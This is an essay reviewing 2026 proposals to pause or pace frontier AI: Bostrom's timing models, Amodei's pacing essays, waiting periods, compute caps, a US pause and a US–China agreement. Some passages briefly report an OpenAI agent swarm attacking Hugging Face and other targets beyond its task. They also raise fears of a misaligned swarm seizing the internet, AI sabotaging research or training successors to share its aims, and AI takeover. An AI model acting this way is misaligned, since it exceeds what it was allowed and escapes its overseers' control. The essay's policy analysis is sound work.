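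The best time to pause is therefore less obvious than in Bostrom's model. Research on more advanced systems may be more useful, but it comes too late to protect people from the earlier steps, and pausing is more dangerous once the existing systems are powerful. The calculation also assumes that development resumes exactly as before. A laboratory that gains computing power during the pause might move faster afterwards, which would cancel some of the benefit.

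### Count future people

Bostrom's best-known earlier work, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), reached almost the opposite conclusion. It argued that a civilisation spread across space could support vast numbers of happy lives, so every year of delay loses an enormous amount in absolute terms. But the resources would last for billions of years, so a one-year delay wastes less than a billionth of the total. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 1% of the total, which is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

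That argument leaves out the danger that something else destroys humanity during the delay. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that includes it. Let μ be the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, and suppose that a successful superintelligence would remove those dangers. The chance that humanity survives until year t and then launches successfully is

e^(−μt) × (1 − p).

Waiting raises 1 − p, the chance of a successful launch, at a proportional rate of λp / (1 − p), and lowers the chance of surviving until then at a rate μ. The best moment comes when the two rates are equal, which gives

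p = μ / (μ + λ).

This is Bostrom's rule with μ in place of m0 and with m1 set to zero. The two views use the same mathematics and differ in what they count as the cost of waiting. For people now alive it is their own death rate, about 2.5% a year. For humanity as a whole it is the much lower rate at which the species might die out. If the risk from superintelligence falls by 10% a year, the best waits are:

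| Whose survival counts | Launch when the risk reaches | Starting risk 10% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Humanity, with a 1% yearly risk from other causes | 9% | 1.4 years | 7.9 years | 16.6 years |
| Humanity, with a 0.1% yearly risk | 0.9% | 22 years | 29 years | 38 years |

The moral disagreement therefore matters even between people who agree on every forecast. If two planners both put the starting risk at 10%, one could reasonably want to launch immediately and the other in 22 years. The second still wants to launch eventually, because any constant background risk would destroy humanity if it lasted long enough.

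Few people hold either view in its pure form. Bostrom says he would not endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered, but thinks it should get some weight in a "moral parliament" of several views. He also argues that governments act more as if they served current citizens than as if they served all possible future people equally. One defender pointed to falling birth rates and weak climate policy as signs that people care little about distant generations. Critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

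Bostrom's short delays depend on giving future generations almost no weight. One commenter reran his basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk of extinction at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. People willing to give up half would wait at least 28 years in every case the commenter examined.

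The two approaches differ most once safety progress slows down. In the five-year scenario, Bostrom's best pause lasts 1.3 years and ends when the fast progress does, with the risk at 20%. Binder's rule gives a best pause of about 5.5 years if other dangers carry a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and about 66 years if they carry 0.1%. It is hard to imagine any company or country keeping a finished superintelligence unused for 66 years while rivals build their own. People who want a delay that long would have to prevent anyone from building the system.

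## Buy time by slowing development

*Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees of AI companies in July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities grow, short of stopping. The signatories wanted the option of buying time for security and oversight, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not say when to use it. One signatory, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, added that pacing would work only if it were international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

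Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed, and went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by a swarm of OpenAI agents that had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

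In 2023 he saw little sense in a pause, because studying the alignment of the models then available would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he now thought that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside every company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step.

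In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely. He proposed a law with five elements, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and announced several voluntary measures.

### A delayed training run

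One of these measures was a delay in pretraining, the initial and largest stage of training a model. According to the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay.

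In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

The effect is small because only the training run waits. Researchers carry on with their experiments, using the best model they already have, and the run eventually starts with six weeks' worth of better methods. The company mainly loses the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. If that model would have made research 6% faster (an invented figure), the loss is

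42 days × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days.

The estimate doesn't include what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If the company makes its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even though superintelligence arrives at almost the same time.

### Waiting periods

Another of Anthropic's measures is a waiting period during which a new model may not help improve later ones. Amodei suggests that the law start with 60 to 90 days and let an agency lengthen the period. Anthropic is experimenting with 14 days.

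Lifland estimates that a 14-day period, if companies maintained it throughout the transition, would delay a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by about 2 weeks and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) by about 4 weeks. A period of 60 to 90 days would delay a SAR by about 2 months and TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months. The estimates for the longer period assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. They are medians of wide distributions, so the real delay could be much shorter or longer.

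A waiting period slows progress more when progress is faster. While models improve slowly, a two-month-old model is almost as useful as the newest. When progress is eight times faster, two months of it equal about 16 months at the old pace, so researchers limited to the older model are at a real disadvantage. This is why the rule delays TED-AI by more than it delays a SAR.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence itself by 126 days, and a 14-day period by 37 days. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results are not an independent check. They concluded that Amodei's proposals would not buy the extra year or two he had asked for.

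Olle Häggström was much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50 when the only safe course was to stop. He now thinks 85 km/h would have been a fairer description of the offer. If six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, as he supposes, six waits of 14 days would total only 12 weeks, and the true delay would be shorter because research continues during each wait. Häggström is right that this is far too little for the danger Amodei describes. Lifland still sees some value in the experiment because it lets a company practise the technique.

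A longer period would do more. *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project wrote a week after the employees' statement, suggested letting companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. That would also delay the point at which AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. The public would probably get each model before the company used it for research, which would give outsiders time to find problems.

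### Caps on research computing

A cap on the computing power used for AI research starts to work immediately. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies regularly disclose how they use their chips, have an independent auditor check the figures, and shift computing power from capabilities research to safety and serving customers. In their example, capabilities research starts with 64% of a company's computing power. They roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

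A formula close to the one Cotra used shows why such a large cut has a smaller effect on speed. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), one version is

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45.

Cutting research computing from 64% to 15% leaves 23% of the original amount. If labour stays the same, progress continues at 0.23^0.45, or about 52%, of its previous speed. But AIs that do research also run on chips. If they do all the work and their number falls in the same proportion, progress drops to 23% of its previous speed. The cap therefore slows progress more as AI takes over the research.

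Tadepalli also argues that Anthropic would have expanded its research computing as AI made its staff more productive. After accounting for that expansion, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the company's recent acceleration to AI itself, compared with METR's guess of 80%. If this is right, a cap would act directly on one of the main causes of the acceleration.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly prefer caps to waiting periods but would ideally combine them, since caps slow progress at once and waiting periods have more effect later. Lifland says Amodei has more faith in blocking models that reach dangerous capabilities without matching improvements in safety. That approach avoids slowing harmless work. But Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares it to driving towards a cliff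 and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. Nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe, so companies might carry on as before with an official stamp of approval.

Caps have the opposite weakness. The AI Futures Project concedes that a constant cap slows development mostly while AI is still relatively weak, although extra time is more valuable later, when AI is more dangerous and can help more with safety research.

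### A national pause and the lead over rivals

The AI Futures Project now wants to go further and pause AI research as soon as possible. In the summer, its members still disagreed about whether aggressive pacing should start at once, but their November forecasts made waiting look much riskier. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

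The US government could enforce a pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. The companies would keep earning revenue but could not train frontier models. People could still make existing models cheaper to run, and companies might generate training data to use after the pause.

How long the United States can pause alone depends on its lead over rivals. The AI Futures Project puts its lead over China at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and algorithms, so they would progress more slowly without new ones to copy. If a six-month lead remained and China continued at half its previous pace, catching up would take

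6 / 0.5 = 12 months.

The US may be able to sustain a partial slowdown for longer. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage is that it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. One leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The American laboratory could therefore use much of its computing power for other things and still keep up.

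A 15% cap would use up slightly more than that advantage. Suppose the Chinese laboratory has 100 units of computing and spends 64 on capabilities research, while the American one has 350. Under the cap, the American laboratory could spend only 52.5. Parrack's argument also depends on export controls that keep advanced chips out of China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Amodei supports three bills on such controls and agrees that America has ways to restrain China besides racing.

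If China can steal the newest American model, racing ahead gives the United States very little lead. Slowing capabilities while improving security could leave it further ahead when AI becomes superhuman. This is a good reason to do the security work first, but the argument doesn't apply to a laboratory that slows down without improving its security.

### Is an agreement with China necessary?

Amodei wants to coordinate with China but considers this the hardest step and barely mentions it in his second essay. Lifland reads him as implying that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, and so would probably require an agreement.

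They disagree mainly about how quickly safety research can reduce the danger. Suppose the risk is 50% and people want it down to 10%. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, that takes about 15 years. To do it in two years, research would have to remove 55% of the remaining risk each year. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would therefore be enough only if safety research progressed very fast. Gaining that time may also require China's cooperation, since he says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

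The AI Futures Project would use a pause to show China that the United States is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei worries more about authoritarian states getting superintelligence first. A pause looks more dangerous to someone who doubts the talks would succeed.

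In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's recommended scenario, the 2029 agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040. The two countries make all AI research public so that dozens of companies can catch up and outsiders can see the dangers. Thomas Larsen, a coauthor, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take many years, "maybe a decade or so," instead of one. In the scenario, the deal comes only just in time. If a SAR arrives in 2027, as Larsen and his coauthors now expect, a deal in 2029 would be too late without an earlier pause.

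Inspectors would also have to find secret data centres and check that declared ones were obeying the rules. If nobody had prepared for this, both countries might have to shut down most of their AI chips at first. Engineers could avoid this shutdown by modifying data centres in advance so that they can run existing models but not train new ones.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Main assumption | Source |
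|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days | Research continues | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | SAR: 2 weeks; TED-AI: 4 weeks | Companies keep it up throughout | Lifland |
| 60–90 day waiting period | SAR: 2 months; TED-AI: 3.5–5 months | Starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement | Lifland |
| 15% cap on research computing | About a year | Starts in January 2027 | Larsen and Dean |
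| Pause in the United States alone | About a year | Ends when China catches up | AI Futures Project |
| International agreement | Years, possibly decades | Both countries keep to it | AI Futures Project |

All these estimates come from one group, which favours slowing down and whose model did not predict November's evidence. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapted that model and changed how quickly AI learns to judge whether a measured improvement has real value. That change alone moved the forecast for TED-AI from June 2027 to February 2029, and this 20-month shift is far larger than the delay from any waiting period in the table. The estimated delays may be more reliable than the dates, because an error in the model affects the forecasts both with and without the rule. The delays could still be wrong if the transition is much slower than the group expects. Waiting periods would then add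 less time, but people would also need it less.

### The case against any slowdown

Some opponents think delay would lead to deaths. In 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowdown of AI would, and he compared those deaths to murder. Others fear losing an industry or a race. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Both made these arguments before the incidents of 2026, and the US government has since partly changed course. Amodei credits the White House with setting up an incident hotline with China and supporting evaluators inside AI companies.

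A newer objection is that development might never restart after a pause. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on rapidly growing investment, which a pause would scare away. This would cause an "AI winter", a long period with little money and slow progress. wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because everyone now alive will eventually die without it.

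In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) thinks the risk that development never restarts is low, because people are unlikely to forget something so valuable. She compares the worry to refusing to let anyone put out a fire on your clothes in case you can never get warm again. A pause that lasted decades could still deprive many people now alive of the benefits, so wolajacy's point counts somewhat against an open-ended ban. It counts much less against a cap that lets companies sell more of their computing to customers, though investors who had paid for rapid growth might still leave.

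### How a pause can backfire

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to stop development and then resume in a worse position. Bostrom favours a short pause late in development, but warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Five of the dangers he lists apply to the proposals here.

A pause that comes too early uses up the lead over rivals while researchers have only weaker systems to study. Waiting periods reduce this problem because they have the most effect late in development. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends adjustable limits on research computing, plus a tax on deploying models above a set capability, to gain more time at the dangerous levels. Supporters of early action reply that a government waiting for the right moment may miss it, since AI may have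 passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees that it has automated coding. Regulators who start with a mild rule also learn how to run a stricter one.

Companies can also evade the rules. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that almost any limit on research fails if a company can break it on chips nobody monitors. A company could also pay another firm to generate training data. The AI Futures Project would ban such purchases, protect whistleblowers and give auditors extensive access. In a longer version of the proposal for a cap, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that their basic auditing method would not withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which would weaken the cap but not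 make it useless.

Computing power can pile up during a long pause. If it keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a company that resumes after three years has almost 16 times as much as when it stopped. If an agreement collapsed, the transition could be faster than it would have been without the agreement. Short national pauses create less of this danger, and limits on new chips would reduce it further. *Plan A* relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat to destroy each other's AI computing if the deal fails. That might deter cheating, but it would make a false accusation very dangerous.

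If nothing terrible happens during the pause, the people who called for it may lose credibility, because some will conclude that the danger was imaginary even if the pause prevented it. A waiting period is easier to defend because it slows development very little if AI isn't speeding up its own progress, so sceptics lose little if they are right. Governments could also state beforehand what they will check and what would end the pause. KatjaGrace responds that the harm from regulating too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating too little. This will convince people who already fear extinction, but it won't restore the trust of those who don't.

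The last danger is that a government keeps the power it acquired to control AI, or uses it against companies it dislikes. The AI Futures Project thinks numerical caps are safer than judgements about each company's risk. The same cap applies to everyone, so favouritism is easier to detect. Outside auditors would help too. Supporters of a slowdown argue that an unrestrained race also concentrates power, since it could leave a handful of people in control of the only superintelligences. That is a good reply to people who see the choice as one between freedom and control, but a permanent inspection system could still do harm. An international agreement would need more intrusive checks than a national cap, and for much longer.

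### Use the time to reduce risk

Slowing AI development doesn't make AI safer unless people use the extra time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes the ability to restrain development from the abilities to make new capabilities safe and to judge how dangerous they are. A pause gives people time to improve the other two abilities. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity.

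*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a company's division of computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers affects the chance of catastrophe. In the model, more safety research reduces later danger. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. This shift doesn't delay any capability. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

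In this model, almost all the benefit comes from safety work rather than delay. But Gan limits how long any capability can be delayed, so the result is weak evidence about a ten-year agreement. The model also assumes that more computing power produces useful safety knowledge, which is uncertain while AI is poor at the research that is hardest to check.

Companies would need to shift researchers as well as computing power to safety work. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. The AI Futures Project would eventually require companies to spend about 25% of their computing on safety research and publish the results. The requirement would start at around 5% while regulators learn to tell whether the work is useful. Publication would discourage companies from passing off capabilities research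 as safety research, because rivals could use the published work.

Larsen and Dean think the year gained by their cap would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use it to negotiate a more durable arrangement. Meanwhile, safety researchers could work, and engineers could secure model weights and build verification tools. If governments spent the whole year arguing about whether to begin, China could catch up before they had achieved anything.
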